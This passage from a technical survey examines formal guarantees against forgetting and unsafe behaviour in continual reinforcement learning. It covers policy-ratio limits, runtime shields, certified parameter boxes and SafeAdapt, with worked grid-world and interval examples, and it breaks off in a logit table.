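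The guarantee requires the source task to keep the same starting states and transitions, and the ratio limit to hold in every state. The projection makes the second condition easy to meet by applying the limit in each state as the agent reaches it. However, the guarantee covers the policy together with the projection, not the trained network alone.

The limit must also always be measured against the original base policy. If engineers measured each update against the policy before it, ten updates at α = 1.05 could make an action 1.63 times as likely as under the base policy. A limit on average divergence, such as CPO's or those common in language-model training, would not support the same argument, because the average can stay small even when an action becomes much more likely in one rare state.

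SPoRt's main advantage over a frozen policy is that it doesn't need a task label. The same limit applies in every task, so the source-task bound holds even if the agent misidentifies the task. An agent with a reliable label would do better to run the stored base policy on the source task, where that policy's chance of a violation is at most ε_base, without the factor of α^T.

Working without a label makes new tasks harder to learn. If a new task depends on a move the base policy makes 1% of the time, an agent with α = 1.05 can make it at most 1.05% of the time. The method therefore suits small refinements of an existing skill better than tasks that call for different behaviour.

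SPoRt requires testing only the base policy, and its bound on every permitted new policy is available before training starts. It is therefore an exception to Anisimov and colleagues' claim that policy-ratio methods cannot give a priori guarantees and need resource-intensive evaluations of the updated policy. This is a further reason to doubt that theirs is the first formal guarantee of source-task safety during adaptation, although SPoRt's is probabilistic and theirs can be deterministic. They are right that SPoRt's bound becomes useless over long episodes.

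The theorem can also cover limited changes in the source task, which a proof for a frozen policy usually can't. Its general form limits the increase in the product of the action probability and the transition probability. Suppose worn brakes raise the chance of a skid from 1% to 1.02% and make no other outcome more than 1.02 times as likely. If the policy limit is 1.03, the combined factor is about 1.05 per step. But if the wear makes possible a failure that was impossible before, no finite factor covers it.

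## Shields: blocking unsafe actions at run time

SPoRt's guarantee covers a policy together with a filter that corrects it at every step, but this filter only compares the new policy with an old one. A shield is a separate program that checks the actions themselves and blocks any that might leave the agent unable to stay safe. Its guarantee does not depend on the policy, so it holds however much the policy has forgotten.

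### Building a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a safety specification and an abstraction. The specification is a rule about what must never happen, written in temporal logic so that it can also cover sequences of events, such as a valve closing too soon after it opens. The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. It can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. For a simulated car, the shield only needed input on which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

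The next step is to treat safety as a game. The agent picks actions, the environment responds with the worst outcomes the model allows, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can ensure that it will never lose. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in this region.

In the following example grid, the robot can move left, right, up or down, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Squares 3 and 4 slope steeply towards the hole, so every move from 3 ends on 4 and every move from 4 ends in the hole.

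| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | goal | wall | wall | wall |

An engineer can find the winning region by elimination:

1. Start with every square except the hole.
2. Remove square 4, because every move from it ends in the hole.
3. Remove square 3, because every move from it ends on square 4.
4. Stop, because squares 1 and 2 both have moves that stay within the remaining set, and the episode ends at the goal.

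The shield therefore blocks only the move right from square 2. A filter that checks one step ahead, as the unsafety labels of Anisimov and colleagues do, would allow this move because square 3 is not a hole. The filter would detect the danger on square 4, but by then every move would be unsafe. Checking one step ahead is enough only if every square the robot can reach has a move that cannot end in the hole.

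Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must never reach 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could take it from 94 to 100. Constructing this shield took less than a second.

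A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. For both types, Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield always has an action to offer and that the system meets its specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also show that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it would be dangerous in some environment consistent with the model.

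### Keeping the source task's shield

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions. If engineers save the source task's shield and switch it on whenever the agent runs that task, the combined system stays safe there after any later update, even if the policy has forgotten the task completely and proposes actions at random. Freezing the policy also gives a guarantee that covers every later update, but a shield lets the network keep improving on the source task.

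The guarantee depends on four conditions. One is that the model includes everything that can happen in the source task. Suppose square 2 ices over, so that a robot moving down may slide right onto square 3. If the model leaves out the slide, the shield allows the move and the robot may end up in the hole. If the model includes it, the shield blocks the move, and the robot is safe but cannot reach the goal.

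The system must also use the shield for the current task, which usually requires a task label. Without a label, engineers could build a single shield from a model that allows the outcomes of every task. In the earlier example, a square has a hole on its left in one task and on its right in the other. Elimination would remove that square, and the shield would keep the agent away from it in both tasks. This works only if the agent never starts on the square and neither task requires crossing it.

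A safe action must exist when the shield takes over, and the proof guarantees one only inside the winning region. Someone might cover the hole for the downstream task and uncover it when the source task resumes. If the robot is on square 3 at that moment, no shield can prevent a fall. Engineers therefore need to control where the agent is when tasks change.

Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the shield must stay on after training. In one version of their method, an agent that proposes an unsafe action receives the reward of the safe action that replaces it. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and such proposals may even be part of its optimal policy. Penalising them discourages them but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

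### Does the policy itself need to be safe?

Anisimov and colleagues accept that a shield can guarantee safety even after the policy adapts without restriction. They object that the policy itself stays uncertified and that its forgetting may go unnoticed, but this matters little to an operator who never switches the shield off.

Operators can easily detect hidden forgetting by counting the shield's interventions. If the shield overruled one action in 10,000 before downstream training and overrules one in 50 afterwards, the operator knows, without anyone being hurt, that the policy has become worse.

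A safe policy is still useful as a second layer of protection, because an engineer may copy the network to a robot without a shield, or a sensor that feeds the shield may fail. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in 0.1% of episodes, and the shield independently fails to stop it 1% of the time. Accidents then happen in one episode in 100,000. If the policy has forgotten so much that it proposes a dangerous action in every episode, accidents happen in one episode in 100.

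Anisimov and colleagues also say that shielding requires an abstract model of the environment, while their own method needs only labels for unsafe actions. But the same labels are enough to build a simple filter that picks the policy's most probable action among those not labelled unsafe. If every state has at least one action not labelled unsafe, this filter gives the same one-step safety without restricting training. The main advantage of their certificate is therefore that it needs no filter at run time.

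### The cost of constant correction

A shield preserves safety but not reward. Suppose the downstream task covers the hole and puts the goal at the far right of the grid, so the policy learns to move right everywhere. Back in the source task, the shield blocks the policy's move right from square 2 and moves the robot left instead. The robot then goes back and forth between squares 1 and 2 until time runs out, without falling into the hole or reaching the goal.

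Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by having the agent rank its actions and the shield choose the highest-ranked safe one. If the policy still ranks "down" second on square 2, the robot reaches the goal. If the policy has forgotten the goal altogether, the ranking may not help. It therefore makes sense to combine a shield, which enforces safety, with elastic weight consolidation or replay, which are meant to preserve performance.

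In one set of experiments, each on a single task, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. Those agents trained with the shield on, so they could adjust to it, whereas an agent that has just returned from another task has not yet had the opportunity to do so.

### Updating a model together with its proof

If the source task itself changes, the old shield's model may be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses this by updating a model and its safety proof together. Each model contains differential equations for the physics, a control program that restricts the agent's actions, and a proof that these restrictions keep the system safe. A theorem prover can check the updated proof.

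One example is a car with an unknown maximum braking rate B. At speed v the car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, and the proof relies on the gap to the obstacle staying larger than that. Since B is a symbol in the proof, engineers can substitute any measured value and the proof still holds. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it at 8 m/s², and 50 metres if worn brakes manage only 4 m/s². More complicated updates add noise to the equations or let a stationary obstacle move.

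Engineers can prepare a set of such models before deployment. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model in the set, and discards any model that an observation contradicts. A car whose brakes may be good or worn starts with the 50-metre rule, and can switch to the 25-metre rule once it has discarded the worn-brake model.

The theorem guarantees that the agent never enters an unsafe state, as long as one model in the set is accurate and every state has an action that is safe under all the remaining models. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every action the agent takes is therefore safe under it.

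This does not protect a car whose brakes wear out after it has discarded the worn-brake model. When a task has several subtasks, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models after each one. They also require every state in which a subtask can end to be a safe starting state for any subtask that may follow.

The same approach could protect a source task. If the full set of models includes the source task's model and the agent restores that set whenever the task changes, the agent only needs to detect the change, not identify which task it has entered. But after each change, it has to act cautiously until it has ruled out the other models.

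Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, with a random error in the car's acceleration in each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method built around a single model. They translated the safety checks into Python by hand for these simulations, so the proofs do not cover the exact code that ran.

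### Filters that adapt without a verified model

Four 2026 papers by Tomashevskiy adapt the filter using risk estimates. Their formal results are weaker than those for a shield because they mostly show that an action passes the filter's own test, which may not match the real danger.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* introduces the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS). It starts with a cost budget for the whole episode and limits the cost of each action to

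(remaining budget / remaining steps) × g,

where g is at most 1 and falls when traffic becomes dense or changes quickly. If a proposed action would exceed the limit, a fallback action replaces it.

Unless g changes, the limit tightens only after an action uses more of the budget than the filter allowed, although the paper describes it as tightening when the budget runs down. With a budget of 2, 100 steps and g equal to 1, the first limit is 0.02. Using all of it leaves 1.98 for 99 steps, so the next limit is also 0.02, and using less raises the next limit.

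The main theorem of CPSS proves that every executed action stays within the limit, assuming that a suitable fallback action always exists. A shield would establish that such an action exists by computing the winning region. If only falling has a cost, CPSS would let the robot in the grid move onto square 3, and the assumption would fail on square 4.

The paper also bounds how much the filter can change the policy's value. If the filter intervenes with probability at most η at each step, and each intervention changes the reward by at most Δ, the value changes by at most ηΔ/(1 − γ). With Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1 for a filter that intervenes 1% of the time and 50 for one that intervenes half the time. However, the proof assumes that an intervention affects only the reward at that step. In the grid, sending the robot left doesn't lower the immediate reward but can stop the robot from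 ever reaching the goal.

In four simulated driving environments, CPSS reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The improvement was much smaller for motorway merging under the strongest changes in traffic, from 0.0254 to 0.0198. These figures may be unreliable, because the tables seem to contain copying errors. In 29 of 32 cases, the standard deviation reported for the collision rate is the same as the one for the minimum distance to other vehicles or the road edge, which is a very different measure.

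LILAC+, Tomashevskiy's merging method that forecasts traffic conditions, has a similar per-step result. If a feasible action exists, the executed action satisfies the constraints the filter constructs. These constraints provide real safety only if the detection and forecasts are accurate, the constraints describe the actual hazards, the method divides the cost budget correctly, and conditions do not change too much within the forecast period.

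In the main test, the unconstrained agent averaged 165.10 violations and a reward of 177.56. Fixed constraints reduced violations to 4.76 and the reward to 119.48, while LILAC+ had 1.55 violations and a reward of 109.70. Most of the drop in violations therefore came from having constraints at all. The detector read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when detection fails.

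*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a filter that tightens when the forecast change is larger than the changes the agent has recovered from before. The paper shows that replacing a blocked action with the lowest-risk permitted one does not raise the predicted risk at the next step, provided the risk estimates rank actions correctly.

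On the merging task, the full method reduced the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4% in the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic conditions. The filter alone, without the reward adjustment, gave a rate of 5.1%, but it had lower peak risk and fewer later violations than the full method. Traffic conditions changed every two steps on average, so each 1,000-step window contained about 500 changes. The experiment therefore can't show how well the agent recovers from a single change. It also lacks a full analysis of task performance, so it is unclear how much the method reduces reward.

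*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also tests its method, FC-Goal, in simulated driving. FC-Goal plans the furthest ahead of these methods. It forecasts conditions at least ten episodes in advance and checks whole sequences of actions against pessimistic predictions of the distance to other vehicles. The paper reports substantially fewer collisions and gives a conditional, high-probability safety analysis over the forecast horizon.

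FC-Goal uses conformal prediction to set its margin for forecasting errors based on the size of past errors. The standard guarantee for this technique requires past and future errors to be statistically interchangeable, and a sudden change of conditions can break that assumption. FC-Goal uses a sliding window of recent episodes to follow slow drift, but this protects less against a sudden change.

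An adaptive filter can also forget earlier tasks, just as a policy can. FC-Goal uses trained networks to recognise conditions and predict distances, and if those networks keep training on new conditions, their predictions for the source task may get worse. To keep a lasting guarantee for the source task, engineers would have to save that task's filter unchanged and switch it back on when the task returns.

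## Certified parameter regions in supervised continual learning

A shield lets training change the policy freely and then corrects the agent's actions. Engineers can instead restrict the training. They first prove that every setting of the weights within certain limits has the required property, then train on new tasks without leaving those limits. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this proof shows how far the weights can move without losing the property. Researchers first developed this approach to continual learning in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers.

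### Bounding the outputs for a range of weights

Tests can't cover a whole region of weights because it contains infinitely many settings. Interval bound propagation replaces each weight with an interval and calculates the lowest and highest value each output could take.

Consider a one-layer network that has two inputs and chooses the larger of its two outputs. The first output's weights are centred on (0.5, 0) and the second's on (−0.2, 0), so for the input (1, 2) the outputs at the centre are 0.5 and −0.2, and the network chooses the first. If every weight can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, each output can change by up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If every weight can move by up to 0.2, each output can change by up to 0.6.

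| Half-width of each interval | First output | Second output | Is the first always larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.5 to 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 1.1 | −0.8 to 0.4 | Not proved |

With a half-width of 0.1, the lowest value of the first output is above the highest value of the second, so the network makes the same choice for every setting in the region. With a half-width of 0.2, the proof fails, and in this case the choice can actually change, because the weights (0.3, −0.2) and (0, 0.2) give outputs of −0.1 and 0.4. The proof works for any half-width below 0.7/6, or about 0.117.

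In a deeper network, the output intervals of one layer become the input intervals of the next. Suppose a layer's weights have centres W and half-widths R, and its inputs have centres z and half-widths r. Its outputs then have centres Wz and half-widths

|W| r + R |z| + R r,

where the bars mean that every entry is made positive. A bias term with its own interval adds to both. If the activation function never decreases, as with the common ReLU function, it can be applied to the two ends of each interval separately. The true outputs always lie within the calculated intervals, so a successful proof is valid. But the intervals may be too wide, so in a deep network a failed proof doesn't show that any setting in the region is bad.

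### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* used this calculation in a method called InterContiNet. After each task, the method stores a box in weight space, defined by a centre and a half-width for every weight. Each new box must lie inside the previous one, so the weights never leave the first task's box.

The box shape is a deliberate simplification. The weights that work well for a task can form a very irregular region, and finding weights that suit several tasks at once is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. Two boxes are easy to intersect by comparing the ends of their intervals, but some good weights lie outside the box and become unavailable.

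Training on each task has two phases. In the first, ordinary training moves the centres within the previous box. In the second, the centres stay fixed, and the half-widths start at the largest values that fit inside the previous box. The method then shrinks them until it can guarantee a chosen share of the network's current accuracy everywhere in the new box.

The guarantee rests on a theorem that bounds the loss on each example for any weights in the box. The bound is the loss calculated from the lowest possible output for the correct class and the highest possible output for every other class. In the earlier example, if the first output is for the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is 0.40 at the centre of the box. Anywhere in the box, it is at most 0.64 for a half-width of 0.1 and at most 0.97 for a half-width of 0.2.

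Write Θₖ for the box stored after task k and Θⱼ for the box stored after a later task. Since Θⱼ lies inside Θₖ,

highest loss on task k in Θⱼ ≤ highest loss on task k in Θₖ ≤ worst-case loss calculated for Θₖ.

The paper prints the first of these inequalities backwards. The direction shown here follows from the paper's own reasoning that Θⱼ lies inside Θₖ.

The same argument bounds accuracy. In one experiment on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% on the first task, so guaranteeing 95% of that accuracy would keep it from falling below about 90.5%. Actual accuracy usually stayed far above the guarantee. Even when the method guaranteed only 5% of the original accuracy, the network stayed above 90% on the first task. But that guarantee was almost worthless, since each task had two classes and guessing would be right half the time.

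This weakness also affects the main results. On handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each, InterContiNet guaranteed 80% or 90% of the accuracy on each task. Its final average accuracy was 98.9% with a task label, compared with 97.0% for EWC. When the network had to distinguish all ten digits without a label, InterContiNet scored 40.7% and EWC scored 18.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, InterContiNet guaranteed only 10% of the accuracy. It scored 72.6% there with a task label, compared with 93.0% for Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs and has no guarantee.

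The guarantee covers only the training examples, not new examples from the same task. The method also uses running averages over recent batches to determine when to stop shrinking the box, so a strict guarantee would need a final check on all the examples. The networks cannot use batch normalisation, because nobody can bound its running averages in advance.

### The largest region that can be proved safe

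Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, object that InterContiNet settles for any valid box, and that its shrinking procedure is unstable. They look for the largest region instead. Let φ be a score for which lower is better, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T that contains the current weights and satisfies

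average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every setting θ′ in T,

where the average is over the examples (x, y) that the task produces. With δ = 0.05, every setting in the region must be at least 95% accurate. A region containing only the current weights can satisfy this, but it allows no learning. If one region contains another, the best result on a new task in the larger region is at least as good, so they maximise the region's size.

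Nobody can solve this problem exactly for regions of any shape. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore mostly use boxes, and replace the true worst average in T with the upper bound B(T) from interval bound propagation. They then look for a balance point of

size(T) + λ (δ − B(T)).

The algorithm alternates between changing the intervals to increase this expression and adjusting the multiplier λ, which works like the cost multiplier in Lagrangian PPO. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the optimisation uses a smooth substitute for it. A final calculation then certifies the finished box using actual accuracy.

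In the one-layer example, equal half-widths can be at most about 0.117. But changing a weight that multiplies the input 2 has twice the effect of changing one that multiplies the input 1, so maximising the box's volume gives the more influential weights a half-width of 0.0875 and the other two 0.175. This makes its volume 27% larger than with equal half-widths.

A large box isn't always useful, however. If an input is always zero on the old task, the weights that multiply it can have intervals of any size without affecting the old answers. Such wide intervals make the box enormous but may not help with the new task. In practice, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes kept growing throughout the optimisation, but the ones that gave the best accuracy on the second task appeared early. They therefore save several boxes during optimisation and choose among them during later training.

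Training stays inside the box by moving any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end after each update. If a weight has an interval from 0.325 to 0.675 and the new task pushes it to 0.9, this projection sets it to 0.675. A stronger push would give the same result, whereas under EWC it would move the weight further. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data chosen to cause forgetting.

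The algorithm calculates a box for each task and keeps the intersection of the boxes. Any weights in the intersection meet the requirement for every task so far.

### From a sample to the whole task

The definition concerns every example the task could produce, but engineers only have a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore tighten the requirement by a margin. For a score between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a permitted failure probability β, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

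√( ln(1/β) / (2N) ).

At 95% confidence, this is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000.

One test can cover the whole region, so engineers don't have to repeat it after each update. For each example, the interval calculation determines whether any weights in the box might give a wrong answer. The proportion of examples for which some weights might do so, plus the margin, is an upper bound on the error rate of every set of weights in the box.

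The examples must be separate from those used to choose the weights and the box. The paper calls for held-out data, but its pseudocode uses the same data set to train the network and to calculate the region. Following the pseudocode literally would give a guarantee only for the examples in that set.

### Experiments on images and language-model embeddings

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a small network with two convolutional layers and one final layer on handwritten digits, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the digits into five tasks. When the network had to recognise all the digits without a task label, its accuracy was competitive with that of methods that have no guarantee. InterContiNet's regions tended to collapse, leaving little room for new tasks.

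A guarantee on the first task can make the second very hard to learn. In a test with two digit tasks and no task label, accuracy on the second task was 20% with the largest box found. Freezing 5% of the weights while calculating the box raised this to 39%, with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The best results came from using a small sample of the second task in advance to identify the weights it would need. With 82.5% of the weights frozen and the rest allowed wide intervals, accuracy reached 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points. This approach helps only if engineers know roughly what the next task will be.

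The extra computing time was moderate. Two digit tasks took 43 seconds in total, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. The paper attributes most of the overhead to calculating the box, but this took 13 seconds, slightly less than half of the extra time. The rest presumably came from training inside the box.

The larger experiments certify only a small part of the network. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the full ResNet18 image network on the first task, then froze it and continued training only a classifier on its features. Their method did better than the others when each task was to distinguish animals from vehicles, although its guaranteed accuracy was lower than what the other methods achieved in practice.

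They did the same with text. They used five language models, including one from OpenAI, to turn online comments into lists of numbers, and trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from them. After training the layer on one collection of comments, they calculated a box for it and adapted the layer to each of five other collections. The guarantees on the original collection were strong enough to be useful, often with a small loss of accuracy on the new one. They similarly adapted a classifier of positive, neutral and negative English text to other languages, with results comparable to EWC's.

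Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present this as evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting and loss of alignment are possible in practical systems built on language models. That is true of the classifier they tested, but the language models' weights never changed, so the experiments provide no such evidence about fine-tuning a language model.

### Why deep networks get narrow intervals

One practical reason to certify only the last layer is that interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, because the calculation ignores relationships between signals. Suppose a hidden signal h lies between 1 and 2, and the network's outputs are h and h − 0.5. The first output is always larger by 0.5, but the outputs' intervals, 1 to 2 and 0.5 to 1.5, overlap, so they can't prove that it is larger.

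This error can grow with every layer. *BARRIER* (2026), a paper on removing information from networks, calls this the wrapping effect. For example, if two signals, each between −1 and 1, pass through eight layers that each rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the pair turns full circle and the signals return to their original values. But each layer multiplies the widths of the calculated intervals by √2, so after eight layers they run from −16 to 16.

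Bounds loosen most for weights in early layers, since their intervals pass through the most later layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the early layers may be effectively frozen and only the last ones can learn. Other verification methods track some relationships between signals, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. *InTAct* (2025) avoids bounding the whole network at once by protecting each layer's response over the range of signals it received on earlier tasks. Its guarantee holds only while the signals stay within those ranges.

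Averaging over examples also loosens the accuracy bound, even in a single layer. Suppose one example is misclassified only if a weight is above 0.6, and another only if the same weight is below 0.4. If the interval for that weight is 0.3 to 0.7, no single value misclassifies both, so accuracy is always at least 50%. But the calculation finds the worst weight for each example separately, so it counts two possible errors and guarantees only 0%.

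### Less room after every task

Suppose the first task allows a weight to range from 0.3 to 0.7. Training on the second task moves it to 0.65, and the second task's box allows 0.55 to 0.75. The intersection is 0.55 to 0.7, less than half the original width. If a third task allows 0.5 to 0.62, only 0.55 to 0.62 remains.

The intersection of the boxes can't become empty as long as each task gets a valid box, because the current weights lie inside all of them. But it may shrink to little more than that one point. The agent may also fail to reach the required accuracy on a new task without leaving the old boxes, in which case the new task has no valid box.

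There is limited evidence on how quickly this happens. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* reports that InterContiNet could still learn after 20 tasks of five image classes each. But in that experiment the method guaranteed only 5% of the original accuracy on each task, and every task had its own output layer, which the boxes did not restrict. A guarantee strong enough to be useful would use up the available room faster.

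Storing examples from earlier tasks can restore some of the room for the weights to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use these examples to calculate a new box around the current weights that meets all the requirements jointly, so it no longer has to fit inside the old boxes. In the hardest digit setting, this approach with a buffer of 15,000 examples gave better accuracy than an established replay method. However, each recalculation uses only 200 examples per task, which requires a margin of nearly 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reusing the same examples weakens the statistical argument further.

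*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of intervals to manage. It gives each task a short list of numbers and applies the intervals to that list. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns the list into the main network's weights. With a task label, HINT scored 79.2% on the 20-task image sequence, compared with 42.0% for InterContiNet, though HINT's main network also had the advantage of batch normalisation. Without a label, HINT can use a list that lies in every task's intervals, but a single network produced this way was only about 15% accurate on the same images.

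HINT's guarantee is weaker than InterContiNet's because the hypernetwork keeps changing. Only a soft penalty discourages it from producing different weights for old tasks, and the penalty checks three points in each task's intervals. The theorem assumes that the final hypernetwork still gives correct answers throughout those intervals, but forgetting could make that assumption false. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty is effective.

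### Repairing a proof after retraining

A property of a network can also cover a continuous range of inputs. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, try to preserve such properties "as long as possible" when a network is retrained. One of their examples is an aircraft collision-avoidance network that must never output "no conflict" for a certain range of inputs. The proof that a property holds consists of an interval for every neuron, and the intervals in each layer imply those in the next.

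Their method draws a few inputs from the protected range, labels them with the old network's outputs and adds them to the new training data. It also penalises neurons whose values leave their intervals. After each round of training, it checks whether the proof still holds. If not, the method looks for a new proof, and if it can't find one, it tries to repair the network.

A repair can change a neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted inputs. Suppose a neuron must stay between 1 and 3, and its weighted inputs now range from 0.5 to 1.5. Any bias from 0.5 to 1.5 works, and the method sets it to 1. But if the weighted inputs range from 0 to 3, the bias would have to be at least 1 and at most 0, so no value works. The method can then widen the neuron's interval as far as the property allows and try again, but if nothing works, the proof is lost.

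Ordinary retraining preserved the property in 37 of 42 collision-avoidance networks, and the full method preserved it in all 42. For networks that classified digits and photographs, the properties required the same answer for all inputs very close to a chosen image. Retraining on new classes broke all 25 of these properties in both networks, while the full method preserved them all. Adding the inputs from the protected range was nearly always enough. Only one of the 45 networks in the main experiments needed a repair, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often repairs succeed.

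Pham and Sun also retrained a digit network four times, adding two digits each time. All 25 properties still held, but accuracy across the ten digits fell to 34.2%. The network was still fairly good at the first two digits, which the properties concerned, and very good at the last two, but its accuracy on the six in between was 0%. A formal guarantee can thus hold while the network forgets earlier tasks that the guarantee doesn't cover. Keeping 20% of the old data raised the final accuracy to 89.5%, and all the properties still held.

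This method checks and repairs each network after training, so it gives no guarantee in advance. But its properties are stronger than InterContiNet's in one respect, because they cover every input in a range, not just a sample. For a robot, such a range could cover every position near the edge of a stairwell.

### What changes when the network is a policy

A region that guarantees high average accuracy may still contain dangerous policies. Suppose a data set has 10,000 states from the source task, and 50 of them are next to a hazard. A guarantee of 99% accuracy allows wrong actions in 100 states, which could include all 50 next to a hazard.

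The stored data are also a problem because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches, whereas an image classifier's answers don't affect which images it receives next. For example, there may be two equally short routes to a goal, one of which passes several holes. The old policy almost never takes the dangerous route, so most of that route's states are missing from the data. If the fork between the routes accounts for 2% of the stored states, a region with 95% guaranteed accuracy can include policies that take the dangerous route there, and these pass the holes in every episode. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the stored states.

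An engineer could solve part of this problem by extending the test on 3,000 held-out episodes from a single updated policy to a whole region of policies, although none of these papers does so. The interval calculation would check that every policy in the region takes the same action as the old greedy policy in every recorded state. If the check succeeds, the same bound of one changed episode in a thousand covers every policy in the region, and the engineer doesn't have to repeat the check after later updates within it. But the region may be too small for the policy to learn much, since the check also rules out harmless changes.

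The alternative is to drop the average and require a safe action in every hazardous state, regardless of how often the agent visits it. This also removes the looseness from averaging, because a single possible error in any of these states rules out the region. It requires a list of the hazardous states and their safe actions, which Anisimov and colleagues use to build a certified region for a policy.

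## SafeAdapt: a certificate for source-task safety during adaptation

SafeAdapt applies the certified parameter boxes used in supervised learning to a policy, but requires safe behavior in every hazardous state instead of a level of average accuracy. Anisimov and colleagues start from a policy that is safe on the source task and compute a box of parameter values in which every policy stays safe on that task. They then keep the parameters inside this box while training on the downstream task. Their theorem gives a deterministic guarantee that covers all later updates in advance, but they have tested the method only on small grid worlds.

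### Labelling the hazards

Anisimov and colleagues assume an unsafety labelling function U(s, a), which equals 1 if action a could lead directly from state s to an unsafe state, and 0 otherwise. A program applies this function to every state-action pair and lists the safe actions in each safety-critical state, defined as a state with at least one unsafe action.

The engineer doesn't have to write this list by hand or know any transition probabilities. In Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, one rule can produce all the labels by marking any move towards an adjacent hole as unsafe.

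But the engineer must know which outcomes are possible. If the ice is slippery, a move can also carry the agent to either side of its intended direction. On a square with a hole to its left, moving up or down could end in the hole, so only moving right is safe. If there are holes to the left and right, no move is safe.

### How much probability the safe actions need

Whether a policy's most probable action is safe is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient, so an optimiser can't work with it directly. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly with the parameters. If a state has k safe actions, the greedy choice is certain to be safe when

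total probability of the safe actions > k/(k + 1).

To prove this, call the total P. The largest of k numbers is at least their average, so the most probable safe action has probability at least P/k, which is more than 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have probability 1 − P, which is less than 1/(k + 1), so each is less probable than that safe action. The most probable action overall is therefore safe.

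A policy whose total probability of safe actions is below the threshold may be safe or unsafe. For example, a state might have two safe actions and one unsafe action, with a threshold of 2/3. A policy with probabilities (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), listing the unsafe action last, is safe because its most probable action is safe. A policy with probabilities (0.38, 0.23, 0.39) has a higher safe total (0.61 compared with 0.60), but it is unsafe because it divides that total more evenly, leaving the unsafe action as the most probable. Training that only raised the safe total, without enforcing a minimum, could therefore make a safe policy unsafe.

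The threshold can't be lower if the test uses only the total probability of the safe actions. For example, if two safe actions each have probability 0.33 and an unsafe action has probability 0.34, the safe total is 0.66, just under 2/3, and the greedy agent takes the unsafe action.

As printed, part 4 of the paper's Proposition 1 states that any policy at or below the threshold is unsafe, but in the paper's own example the policy (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) is below the threshold and safe. The label of part 4, "non-completeness", suggests Anisimov and colleagues meant that a policy with a low total is not necessarily unsafe. Another counterexample in the appendix uses a threshold of 1/2 where the paper's formula gives 1/3. Neither error affects the theorem, which relies only on the result proved above.

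### Computing the box and staying inside it

Anisimov and colleagues call their box a Rashomon set, a term from statistics for a set of different models that perform about equally well. The box is centred on the source policy's parameters and has a separate half-width αᵢ for each parameter. The algorithm maximises the sum of log αᵢ, which is equivalent to maximising the box's volume, while keeping the safe total above the threshold in every safety-critical state. They compute the bounds with interval bound propagation and use the optimisation method that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed for supervised learning.

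All states share one threshold, M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any safety-critical state. In a grid with four moves, M is at most 3, so the threshold is at most 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 is stricter than necessary for a state with only one safe move, where 0.5 would be enough. In a problem with hundreds of actions, the threshold could be very close to 1.

The following illustration shows the check for one state with two safe actions and one unsafe action. Suppose that, over the whole box, the logits have these ranges:

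| Action | Lowest logit | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Safe action 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe action | 0.2 | 1.8 |

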